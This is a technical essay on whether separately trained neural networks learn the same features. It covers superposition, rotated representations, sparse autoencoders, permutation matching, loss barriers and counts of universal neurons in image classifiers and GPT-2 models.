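# Rotated and superposed features as a limit on matching neurons between networks

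## Neurons, features and the claim that separate runs learn the same ones

A neural network starts training from random weights. Two copies of one architecture that start from different random numbers, or *seeds*, finish with different weights but usually perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier on the ImageNet collection of photographs to accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then asked whether networks that perform so similarly also learn similar internal representations.

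Interpretability researchers usually study one trained network at a time, and their explanations are more useful if other training runs produce the same parts. The essay *Zoom In* proposes a strong version of the claim that they do, called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. A common way to look for shared parts is to reorder the neurons of one network until they line up with the neurons of another. Whether a successful match means that both runs learned the same features depends on how those features are distributed across the neurons in a layer.

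### Neurons and features

For an input x, a layer of a network produces a list of d numbers, its activation vector h(x). A neuron is one coordinate of that vector. Together, the neurons form a basis, a set of axes for describing the vector. The same vector has different coordinates on a different set of axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture singles out, but counting any coordinate as a neuron makes it easier to compare layers of different kinds.

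A feature is harder to pin down. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human would understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They prefer the last and admit that it is slightly circular. For a comparison of training runs the circularity is more serious than that. If a property counts as a feature only when network after network gives it a neuron, then large networks share their features by definition and there is nothing left to measure. A more modest definition avoids the problem: a feature is a property of the input that a given network represents, and the network represents it as a direction in activation space. With F features,

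h(x) = z₁(x)w₁ + z₂(x)w₂ + … + z_F(x)w_F

where zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on input x and wᵢ is the fixed direction that stands for it. The strengths may depend on the input in very complicated ways. Only the step from strengths to activations is linear. That step is a hypothesis, though one with evidence behind it, such as word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen" (a result that has its critics).

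### Three ways to store features

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "cat" and "car". In the simplest arrangement, each feature has its own neuron, so the cat direction is (1, 0) and the car direction is (0, 1). The first neuron's activation then measures how strongly the cat feature is present.

If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, cat becomes (0.71, 0.71) and car becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron now rises with cat and falls with car, and the second rises with either feature, so neither is a cat neuron. No information is lost, because the two directions are still at right angles and the dot product of h with the cat direction still gives the exact strength of cat. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note on how networks spread information over neurons, calls this a trivial sense of "distributed" because the geometry is unchanged.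 But the rotation matters for matching neurons, because a second network that keeps cat and car on separate neurons has no neuron that behaves like either of these two, even though it represents the same features.

When a layer's activation function acts on each coordinate separately, the coordinate axes differ from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*, which encourages features to align with single neurons rather than rotated directions but does not guarantee it. Their examples of representations without a privileged basis are word embeddings and a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

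The remaining arrangement is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can all be at right angles to each other, so some features must overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a dot product that reads one feature also picks up about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of its neighbour's strength. This interference does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together,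 and a non-linear activation function can filter out part of it. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so high-dimensional spaces have room for far more features.

Both rotation and superposition produce *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties, so finding such a neuron does not show which of the two caused it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that a case for superposition needs two separate premises. The first is that there are more features than neurons. The paper defends this as plausible, since GPT-3 has five million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. The second is that the neuron axes are meaningful, so that the model would have used one neuron per feature if it had enough neurons. The paper supports this with a measurement in which individual neurons predicted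 features better than random combinations of neurons did. The distinction between rotation and superposition matters for comparing networks because a suitable rotation turns the tilted cat and car back into separate neurons, but no rotation can turn five directions in a plane into five separate axes.

To separate superposed features, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that reconstructs the activations of the first, which stays frozen. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an encoder turns the activation vector h into a code c = ReLU(Mh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and c typically has more entries than h. A decoder then builds the reconstruction ĥ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, a sum of learned directions f weighted by the code. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖c‖₁. The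 second term is a constant times the sum of the code's entries, and it pushes most of them to zero, so each reconstruction uses only a few directions. A *dictionary latent* is one of these directions together with its activation on each input. Cunningham and colleagues take the decoder directions from the rows of M, whereas the design in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) learns the encoder and decoder separately. If h is a sparse sum of feature directions, the learned directions should be close to the true ones. The usual score for the reconstruction is *explained variance*, which *SynthSAEBench* (2026) defines as 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² to the total variance of h. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean activation scores 0. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*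 (2026) points out that the error can exceed the variance, which makes the score negative.

### Why the order of neurons is arbitrary

Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where σ is an activation function that acts on each neuron separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in every row and column and reorders the entries of any vector it multiplies. Replace W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. The network now computes

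W₂Pᵀ σ(P(W₁x + b₁)) + b₂

Because σ acts the same way on every coordinate, reordering the coordinates before applying σ gives the same result as reordering them afterward: σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). Since PᵀP is the identity, P and Pᵀ cancel, leaving the original f(x). Moving each neuron to a new place in the list, along with its incoming and outgoing weights, therefore doesn't change the function. This is the *permutation symmetry* of a hidden layer.

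A rotation would not pass the same test. For σ = ReLU and z = (1, −1), applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which a 45-degree rotation sends to (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so vectors can be rotated freely only where no such function is applied to them.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate in *Git Re-Basin* that reordering the neurons in a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons gives about 10³⁴⁹⁸ weight settings that all compute the same function. The seed alone determines which of these a training run reaches.

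### Loss barriers and the permutation conjecture

Suppose someone averages the weights of a trained network with those of its own shuffled copy. The two compute the same function, but the average blends each neuron with an unrelated one, and the result is usually much worse than either. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, measure this kind of damage with the *loss barrier* between two weight settings θ₁ and θ₂:

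B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1−α)L(θ₂)) ]

L is the loss, and α gives the position on the straight line between the two settings. The second part of the formula is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one end to the other, and the barrier is the most that the actual loss exceeds this value. An earlier definition subtracts the average of the two end losses instead, which gives the same barrier when they are equal. If the barrier is about zero, the two networks are *linearly mode connected*. Networks from different seeds often are not. On the training data, Entezari and colleagues found a barrier of 0.02 between networks with one hidden layer that classify handwritten digits, but 0.90 between 18-layer image networks (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

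They conjecture that such barriers come from the arbitrary order of neurons. More exactly, most solutions that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard training method) reaches belong to a set of networks whose neurons can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two networks in the set. The formal version requires the networks to be wide enough. They leave aside another symmetry of ReLU networks, scaling up a neuron's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights to compensate, reasoning that SGD tends towards one balanced scaling anyway.

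The original evidence was indirect because nobody can search all the permutations. Entezari and colleagues instead randomly shuffled the neurons of a single trained network, measured the barriers between the shuffled copies, and compared these with the barriers between networks from separate runs. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets of barriers looked alike, as expected if separate runs differ only in the order of their neurons. In deep networks, they could plausibly look alike for other reasons, since barriers level off at a high value in both cases. The paper's theorem covers untrained, randomly initialised networks with one wide hidden layer.

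Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, later showed that people had been reading the conjecture in two ways. The weak reading is that every *pair* of networks has some permutation that removes the barrier between them. The strong reading is that each network can be permuted once so that all pairs connect. They argue that the formal conjecture, with a mild extra assumption, implies the strong reading, but that many citations quote it as the weak one. They also argue that the experiments up to then supported only the weak reading, and only for sufficiently wide networks. They do not treat a failed search as evidence either way, since a better search might still find the permutation.

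### From matched neurons to shared features

The conjecture is about loss and does not mention features. Features come in through the reasons people give for matching neurons. Ainsworth and colleagues motivate one of their matching methods by the intuition that two models must learn similar features to accomplish the same task, and in another method they treat each row of the first weight matrix as a single feature. The inference is that if one can reorder the neurons of network B to match those of network A, and each neuron carries a feature, then A and B learned the same features. The premise that each neuron carries a feature fails for rotated and superposed features, and we can then conclude little from a poor match about what the networks share.

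Success is not conclusive either, at least if it means a low barrier. Under the theorem about random initialisation, even networks that have not learned anything can be matched without a barrier. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) proves that two networks need similar activation patterns to connect after reordering, which supports inferring shared features from a low barrier. But it leaves open that networks relying on *different* input properties of equal complexity could produce similar enough patterns to connect. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) studies connectivity in a regime where the two models' computations run almost independently inside the merged network. A low barrier there would not require the models to have any feature in common.

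"The networks learned the same features" can therefore mean at least three things. Li and colleagues already separated them in outline: they looked for one-to-one neuron matches, asked whether failures arose because one network's space was a rotated version of the other's, and reported groups of neurons that spanned the same small subspaces in several networks along different axes. Writing h_A and h_B for the activations of corresponding layers, the claims are:

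- **(a) Same neurons up to order.** Some permutation P gives h_B(x) ≈ P h_A(x) on every input.
- **(b) Same geometry up to rotation.** Some orthogonal map Q, which preserves lengths and angles and may include a reflection, gives h_B(x) ≈ Q h_A(x).
- **(c) Same set of features, however arranged.** The same strengths zᵢ(x) underlie both layers, but each network may assign its own directions to them.

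If the match is exact, (a) implies (b), because a permutation is a special case of an orthogonal map, and (b) implies (c), because Q maps every feature direction of A to a direction in B. If the match is only approximate, (b) may not imply (c), because a rotation can reproduce most of the variance and still miss features that are weak or rare.

The reverse implications do not hold. The tilted cat and car satisfy (b) but not (a). The pentagon satisfies (c) but not (b) if network A places its five features around it in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and network B places them in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Features 1 and 2 are then 72 degrees apart in A and 144 degrees apart in B, so an input that contains both at full strength gives an activation vector of length 1.62 in A and 0.62 in B. Rotation preserves length, so no rotation can turn A's activations into B's, even though both networks represent the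 same five features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of small networks from different seeds and found that this happens in practice, with shared features spread over the neurons in different ways.

Claim (c) is the closest to what people usually mean by shared features, and it is the hardest to test, because it needs a list of the features in each network. SAEs are the main candidate for producing such a list, but the list can be incomplete even when the SAE explains nearly all the variance, and it can change between training runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance, nearly all of which lies along one dominant direction, and miss 33.0% of the variance outside it. Paulo and Belrose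 (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAE's seed, and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. The other latents may be less arbitrary than they seem. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find that the latents which fail to reappear have little individual effect and reflect small subspaces that do recur, which each SAE divides up differently. Since two dictionaries can disagree even when they come from the same network, a comparison of dictionaries from two networks needs that same-network disagreement as its baseline.

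## How permutation matching works and what a low barrier shows

There are too many orderings of the neurons to try them all, so a search needs a way to decide which neurons to match. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three methods: comparing the neurons' activations, comparing their weights, or training the permutation directly on the loss of the averaged network. *Model Merging* (2026) still describes the same three.

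### Activation matching

Activation matching starts by running both networks on the same inputs and recording what every neuron does. For each layer separately, it then looks for the permutation P that minimises

Σ ‖h_A(x) − P h_B(x)‖²

where the sum runs over the inputs x. Expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on P: the products of each neuron's activation in A with its partner's activation in B, added up over the inputs. Li and colleagues had used correlations, which also correct for each neuron's mean and spread, and Ainsworth and colleagues found that both versions work equally well for merging networks. Correlations are easier to interpret, though. ReLU activations are never negative, so the raw products can be large for two unrelated neurons that both happen to be active most of the time.

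Suppose each network has three neurons in the layer, with these correlations between them:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A permutation picks one entry from every row and every column, and the best permutation has the largest total. Taking the largest entry first pairs A1 with B1, but the other two pairs then add only 0.4 either way, for a total of 1.3. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.7, and no other permutation has a larger total. A1 isn't paired with its best match here because B1 is also the only good match for A2. With three neurons, there are only six permutations to check. For larger layers, the Hungarian algorithm finds the exact optimum of this *linear assignment problem* in polynomial time.

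### Why the matched correlations need a baseline

A3 has no correlation above 0.2 with any neuron in B, but it still gets a partner because the assignment step must match every neuron. This step returns a permutation for any two layers of the same size, even if one network classifies digits and the other classifies birdsong. A matching alone is therefore no evidence of shared features. Evidence would be matched pairs that correlate more strongly than those the same procedure produces for networks with no shared features.

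Part of that baseline is sampling noise. Over n independent inputs, the measured correlation between two unrelated neurons varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The highest correlation among 512 candidates will typically be about three standard deviations above zero, which is roughly 0.3 with 100 inputs and 0.03 with 10,000. A matched correlation of 0.3 could therefore come entirely from picking the best candidate in a small sample, but could be a real effect in a large one. Pairing A's activations on each input with B's activations on a different, randomly chosen input would measure this noise directly.

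But more data won't remove the rest of the baseline. Two untrained networks given the same photographs will both have neurons that respond to overall brightness, and those neurons will correlate. Running the whole matching procedure on untrained copies of the architecture would show how much of the correlation arises without training.

Matched neurons can correlate well above both baselines without carrying the same feature. Suppose we match the network with the tilted cat and car directions to one with a separate neuron for each feature. If the strengths of cat and car are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the cat neuron correlates at 0.71 with both tilted neurons, and the car neuron correlates at −0.71 with the first and 0.71 with the second. The best permutation pairs cat with the first and car with the second, for an average correlation of 0.71, even though the tilted network has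 no separate neuron for cat or car.

### Matching weights, or training on the loss

Weight matching uses no data. It assumes that two neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights compute similar things, so it looks for the permutations of all layers that together bring B's weights as close as possible to A's. The layers depend on each other because reordering the neurons in one layer also reorders the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that with more than two weight matrices the joint problem is NP-hard, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a constant factor of the optimum, assuming P ≠ NP.

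They get around this by solving one layer at a time. With the other layers' permutations fixed, the score for pairing neuron i of A with neuron j of B is

S_ij = (incoming weights of i)·(incoming weights of j) + (outgoing weights of i)·(outgoing weights of j)

with B's weights already in the current order of the neighbouring layers. Finding the best permutation for this one layer is again a linear assignment problem. The algorithm goes through the layers in random order, updates each permutation, and repeats until nothing changes. It always stops, usually within seconds or a few minutes, though not necessarily at the best overall solution.

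The third method minimises the loss of the network halfway between A and the permuted B. Permutations are discrete, so gradient descent cannot adjust them in small steps. The method therefore keeps an unrestricted set of weights alongside B. At each step it finds the permutation of B closest to those weights, computes the loss with that permutation, and applies the resulting gradient to the unrestricted weights. This technique is called a straight-through estimator. The method produced the lowest barriers of the three by a fairly small margin, but it required much more computation. Importantly, its objective does not require paired neurons to resemble each other.

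### Barrier results since 2022

With all three methods, Ainsworth and colleagues reached a barrier of zero between plain fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They also reported the first zero barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, using weight matching on much wider versions of ResNet-20. At normal width the barrier remained, and on ImageNet matching reduced it by 67%. They also constructed a pair of weight settings that no permutation connects, so connectivity must depend partly on the kind of solution that training finds and not on the architecture alone.

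These results were hard to square with earlier ones. In 2020 Singh and Jaggi had used a more flexible alignment method on ResNet-18, and their averaged network reached only 77% on CIFAR-10, about 16 points below the originals. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, traced the conflict to a detail in the Git Re-Basin code. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced batch normalisation, the usual way of rescaling activations in a ResNet, with layer normalisation. The difference matters because averaging two networks shrinks the variation in their activations. If matched neurons X₁ and X₂ have equal variance and correlation ρ, then

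Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (1 + ρ)/2 · Var(X₁)

Jordan and colleagues give 0.4 as a typical correlation between matched neurons, at which averaging them leaves 70% of the variance. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but they expected the loss to compound with depth and found that it did. By the last layer of an averaged 35-layer network, the activations hardly varied between inputs. Layer normalisation limits this loss by rescaling the activations for every input, whereas batch normalisation applies fixed factors after training.

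Their repair measures each neuron's mean and standard deviation in the two original networks, then rescales and shifts the corresponding neuron in the averaged network so that its statistics match the average of the two. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised the averaged network's accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, against 95.5% for the originals. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised accuracy from under 1% to 56.5%, still about 20 points below the originals. They acknowledge that a network with rescaled activations is no longer strictly on the straight line between the other two, so the result supports a slightly weaker claim than the original conjecture.

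A high barrier can thus appear between networks whose neurons match reasonably well, because averaging changed the scale of the activations. The correlation of 0.4 also makes it hard to infer shared neurons from a low barrier. If the networks had learned the same features on the same neurons, the correlation would be 1. At 0.4, a neuron linearly predicts only 16% of its partner's variance. We can't tell from the barrier what produces this average. Two fifths of the neurons could have perfect partners and the rest none, or all the pairs could be moderately correlated. The average could also come from rotation, since a feature spread evenly over six neurons correlates with each of them at 1/√6, or about 0.41.

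*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) adapts weight matching to networks that route each input through a few of many sub-networks. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that barriers between transformers often remain after permutation. Sharma and colleagues found that a single permutation can align two networks at every step of their training, which would be surprising if each match were an accident of the final weights.

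### What weight matching aligns

The obvious explanation for the success of weight matching is that it brings the two sets of weights so close together that their average is close to both. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured the distances and found that this isn't so. They compared weight matching with a variant of the loss-trained method:

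| Network and data | Barrier, weight matching | Distance removed | Barrier, loss-trained | Distance removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11 (4× width), CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 6.6% | 0.060 | 0% |
| ResNet-20 (16× width), CIFAR-10 | 0.167 | 7.0% | 0.119 | 0% |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | −0.183 | 17.9% | −0.342 | 2.9% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | −0.033 | 20.3% | −0.037 | 8.9% |

VGG-11 is a convolutional network without skip connections, and Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing. A negative barrier means that the averaged network had a lower loss than the originals. If two weight vectors of equal length are at right angles, removing 7% of the distance between them raises their cosine similarity from 0 to only about 0.13. At such distances, the usual local approximation of the loss is very inaccurate. For VGG-11, it predicts a barrier of 2.96, more than eighty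 times the measured value.

Their own explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along the direction v, multiplies it by the singular value s, and sends the result out along the direction u. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. Permuting neurons changes the directions but not the singular values, which in the hidden layers are nearly the same from seed to seed anyway. Rewritten in these terms, the weight-matching objective is to maximise

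Σ s_i s_j (u_i · P u_j)(v_i · P′ v_j)

summed over all layers and all pairs of pieces, with i from network A and j from network B. P and P′ are the permutations of the layer's outputs and inputs. Pieces with large singular values dominate the sum, so the search aligns them first. These are also the pieces that matter most in use, because Ito and colleagues found that the activations entering a hidden layer lie mainly along its leading v's.

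They illustrate the point with two 3-by-3 matrices. Both have singular values of about 1.32, 0.96 and 0.28 and share the leading pair of directions, but differ in the other two pairs. The distance between the matrices is 1.24, which is large relative to their norms of about 1.65. Yet both produce the same output for any input along the shared leading direction, (0.974, −0.077, 0.213). Two layers can therefore behave alike on the inputs that actually occur even if most of their weights differ.

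The score R measures how far this happens in trained networks and is 1 when all singular directions agree. Before matching, R was close to 0. After weight matching, it rose most for the directions with large singular values, but even then it reached only about 0.2 for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. Activation matching gave similar results. The loss-trained permutations had comparable barriers, but R was only 0.036 for VGG-11 and 0.013 for ResNet-20, so they had hardly aligned the singular directions.

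### Can the barrier vanish without matching neurons?

It can, and a small construction shows how. Take two networks with four hidden ReLU neurons and no biases. Network A uses only neurons 1 and 2, and network B uses only neurons 3 and 4; all the other weights are zero. In the average of the two, every active neuron has half its original incoming weights and half its outgoing ones, so it contributes a quarter of what it did before. The output is

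¼ f_A(x) + ¼ f_B(x)

The averaged network predicts the class with the highest total when the outputs of the two original networks are added. No active neuron in A has a counterpart in B, and the two networks could rely on completely different features. The loss barrier can also be negligible. With two classes, if each network's output for the correct class is 20 higher than for the other class, the averaged network's is still 10 higher, which gives a cross-entropy loss of about 0.00005.

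Something close to this happens in very wide trained networks. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged independently trained networks without reordering their neurons. They corrected the scale of the outputs with a single constant, much as the construction would require. At 32 times the normal width, ResNet-20 then had a barrier of 0.087 on CIFAR-10 and lost 2.7 points of accuracy. Weight matching gave 0.173 and 5.1 points, though with a wide spread between trials. Accuracy also stayed high when they shuffled the neurons at random before averaging. Most neurons in these networks were almost inactive, and the active ones overlapped less between the two networks as width increased. The averaged network behaved like an ensemble of the originals. Here too the two runs may have learned the same features, but the low barrier isn't evidence that they did,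 since pairing neurons at random works about as well.

The effect required very wide networks trained on small image collections, and it disappeared in VGG-11 and ResNet-20 when weight decay, the penalty on large weights, was reduced from 0.003 to 0.0001. At more ordinary widths, however, a permutation can help to produce it. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* chooses permutations so that each network's weights give almost zero output when applied to the other's activations. It then merges a network trained on MNIST with one trained on Fashion-MNIST by adding their weights. Digits and clothing may share some edges and strokes, but this merger is not proof that the two networks learned the same features.

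### How much a low barrier can still support

Someone who reads low barriers as evidence of shared features can accept all of this and still argue that how the barrier was lowered matters. Weight and activation matching look for similarity, and finding it lowers the barrier at widths where unmatched networks have a large one. Weight matching also has trouble where one would expect the features to differ. According to *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, it struggles to merge the digit and clothing networks. Ainsworth and colleagues observed that barriers after matching are high early in training and fall as the networks learn, although they also cite work that connected networks at initialisation using a permutation found at the end of training.

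I find the evidence from three networks the most persuasive part of this reply. If permutations align B and C with A because all three networks share some structure, B and C should also be aligned with each other. Ito and colleagues (2024) found that they were under weight matching. R between B and C was clearly above zero, although they had not matched the two directly, and the barrier between B and C was lower than with the loss-trained method.

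A direct test can also separate the two explanations. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) attributes low barriers to a condition that holds if the next layers of both networks treat a given activation vector the same way. The test is therefore to feed A's activations into the next layer of the permuted B. If the output resembles what A's own next layer produces, the two layers use the same directions. If it is close to zero, the networks use different directions in the same space. In the very wide networks studied in 2025, the output shrank towards zero as width increased, so the barriers fell because the networks shared space without using the same directions.

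At most, the reply shows that separate runs share the few singular directions that carry most of the activity in each layer. That similarity is real, but a singular direction usually involves many neurons, so two networks can share it without any single neuron in one matching a neuron in the other. It is also little evidence that the runs share weak or rare features. Suppose a feature matters on one input in 10,000, and the averaged network loses it, which adds 5 units of loss each time. The barrier rises by only 0.0005, while the barriers that Ito and colleagues measured for ResNet-20 had a standard deviation of 0.035 across mergers.

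## How many neurons have a one-to-one counterpart in another run

A loss barrier gives only indirect evidence about neurons. Several studies have compared neurons directly, by finding the most similar neuron in another network for each neuron in a trained network and recording how similar the two are. The share of neurons with a good match ranges from most of those in the first layer of an image classifier to about one in eighty in a language model.

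### Why hidden neurons should match at all

We should expect some matches in a hidden layer, because the activation function can lose information when features are rotated away from the neurons. Suppose the strengths of the cat and car features are never negative. If each feature has its own neuron, ReLU passes both strengths on unchanged. After a 45-degree rotation, the two neurons receive 0.71(cat − car) and 0.71(cat + car). An image with both features at strength 1 gives (0, 1.41). An image with no cat and a car at strength 2 gives (−1.41, 1.41), which ReLU also turns into (0, 1.41), so later layers receive the same input for both images. A large positive bias on the first neuron would prevent this, but the neuron would then be active for every input and its ReLU would do nothing.

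*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers a two-layer network without an activation function. The network's output depends only on the product W₂W₁, which equals (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁) for every invertible matrix M, so any basis for the middle layer works as well as any other.

This explains why a network might put features on single neurons, but two runs could still put different features there. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) derives shared axes from the constraints of the task. As de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues summarise the idea in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks trained on them tend to end up with similar ones. With an elementwise activation function, the similarity should extend to single neurons.

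Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether particular axes help performance. They trained 180 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that pushed one layer's neurons towards or away from those of a reference network. The networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate at every layer tested, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. But penalizing a network for having neurons like the reference's may also discourage it from learning the same features along any axes, so the choice of axes may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy.

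### Early counts in image classifiers

Li and colleagues made the first counts in 2015, on their four ImageNet classifiers. They measured the correlation between neurons over the whole validation set, treating each position in an image as a separate input for the convolutional layers. They then matched the neurons using both the one-to-one assignment described earlier and *semi-matching*, which pairs each neuron with its most correlated partner even if another neuron already has that partner. In the three-neuron example above, semi-matching would pair both A1 and A2 with B1, raising the average correlation from 0.57 to 0.63.

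With semi-matching, the best pairs in each layer had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The share of neurons with a partner above 0.5 varied greatly with depth:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons in the layer | Partner above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 | 83% |
| 2 | 256 | 63% |
| 3 | 384 | 37% |
| 4 | 384 | 8% |
| 5 | 256 | 25% |

These correlations have no baseline subtracted, and the threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because two neurons correlated at that level share only a quarter of their variance. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships, changed only one of the eight best pairs in the first layer.

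Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same small subspace. If one network represents faces with six neurons and the other with five, one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated one.

To look for such cases, they trained a linear layer to predict each neuron in one network from all the neurons in the same layer of another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, the prediction error was 0.17 without a penalty, and 0.235 when the penalty left an average of 4.7 neurons predicting each target. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted each target almost as well as all of them did, with an error of 0.39 against 0.37. For scale, the error was about 0.5 in every layer under the heaviest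 penalty, which presumably left the weights too small to predict much. Grouping the neurons by these weights mostly gave pairs with one neuron from each network. Some groups were larger, such as one with four neurons from each network that spanned the same four-dimensional subspace.

For layers three to five, the error was between 0.43 and 0.48 even without a penalty. The networks may have learned different features there, but Li and colleagues also suspected a problem with the fitting. A light penalty lowered the error in all three layers, so the unpenalised fit was not the best linear prediction available. The low match rates in the middle of the network therefore remained unexplained.

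*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) replaced correlations with a stricter criterion for groups. Run a network on d inputs and write each neuron's outputs as a list of d numbers. A group of neurons X in one network *exactly matches* a group Y in the other if

span(X) = span(Y)

where the span is the set of all weighted sums of the group's lists. In practice, the criterion allows a small error ε. The groups can differ in size, so the six face neurons and the five would match if they covered the same subspace. The two tilted neurons would match the cat and car neurons as well, provided that no activation function had cut off their negative values. For each neuron, the algorithm then searches for a minimal pair of matching groups that contains it.

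The paper found very few small groups of neurons that matched between networks. Layers near the output were similar as a whole, which it attributes to both networks having to produce the same outputs. It concludes that "almost no single neuron (or a small set of neurons) learn similar representations".

Much of the apparent disagreement with the 2015 result comes from the standard for a match. At a correlation of 0.5, 87% of a neuron's length (after subtracting its mean) lies outside the line that its partner spans, so the pair would fail for any small ε. Even the first-layer predictions of Li and colleagues left a substantial error. A group also fails if one of its neurons lies outside the other group's span, however well the rest fit. *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019) disputes the measure itself. The two earlier studies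 are compatible if early layers share small subspaces approximately but almost never exactly.

### Counts in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made the most careful count in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared five copies of GPT2-medium trained on the same data with different seeds. The neurons they studied are in the hidden layers of the feed-forward blocks, where the activation function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, acts on each neuron separately. They computed the correlation between each neuron in copy *a* and every neuron in all layers of the other four copies, over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

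For the baseline, they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which is approximately a random rotation, and looked for the best partner among the resulting mixtures. A neuron's *excess correlation* is

ϱᵢ = average over the other copies m of [ maxⱼ ρ(i, neuron j of m) − maxⱼ ρ(i, mixture j of m) ]

where ρ is the correlation. The second term is what the neuron would score if the other network's neurons were no better than arbitrary directions. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron *universal* if its excess correlation is above 0.5, and they acknowledge that there is no principled place for the threshold.

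In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT2-small. The criterion is strict in that a neuron that correlates at 0.9 with its partner in every copy still fails if a random mixture reaches 0.45. But it allows several neurons to share one partner, so the matches are not strictly one-to-one. The matches are still unlikely to be accidents, because a neuron that had a partner in one copy usually had one in all of them. For universal neurons, the best correlation was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar copy than in the least similar one.

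These percentages can't be compared directly with the 83% or the 8% from 2015. Li and colleagues subtracted no baseline, but they also searched only the corresponding layer of one other network. The first layer of an image classifier is also a special case because it has just 96 channels and acts directly on pixels.

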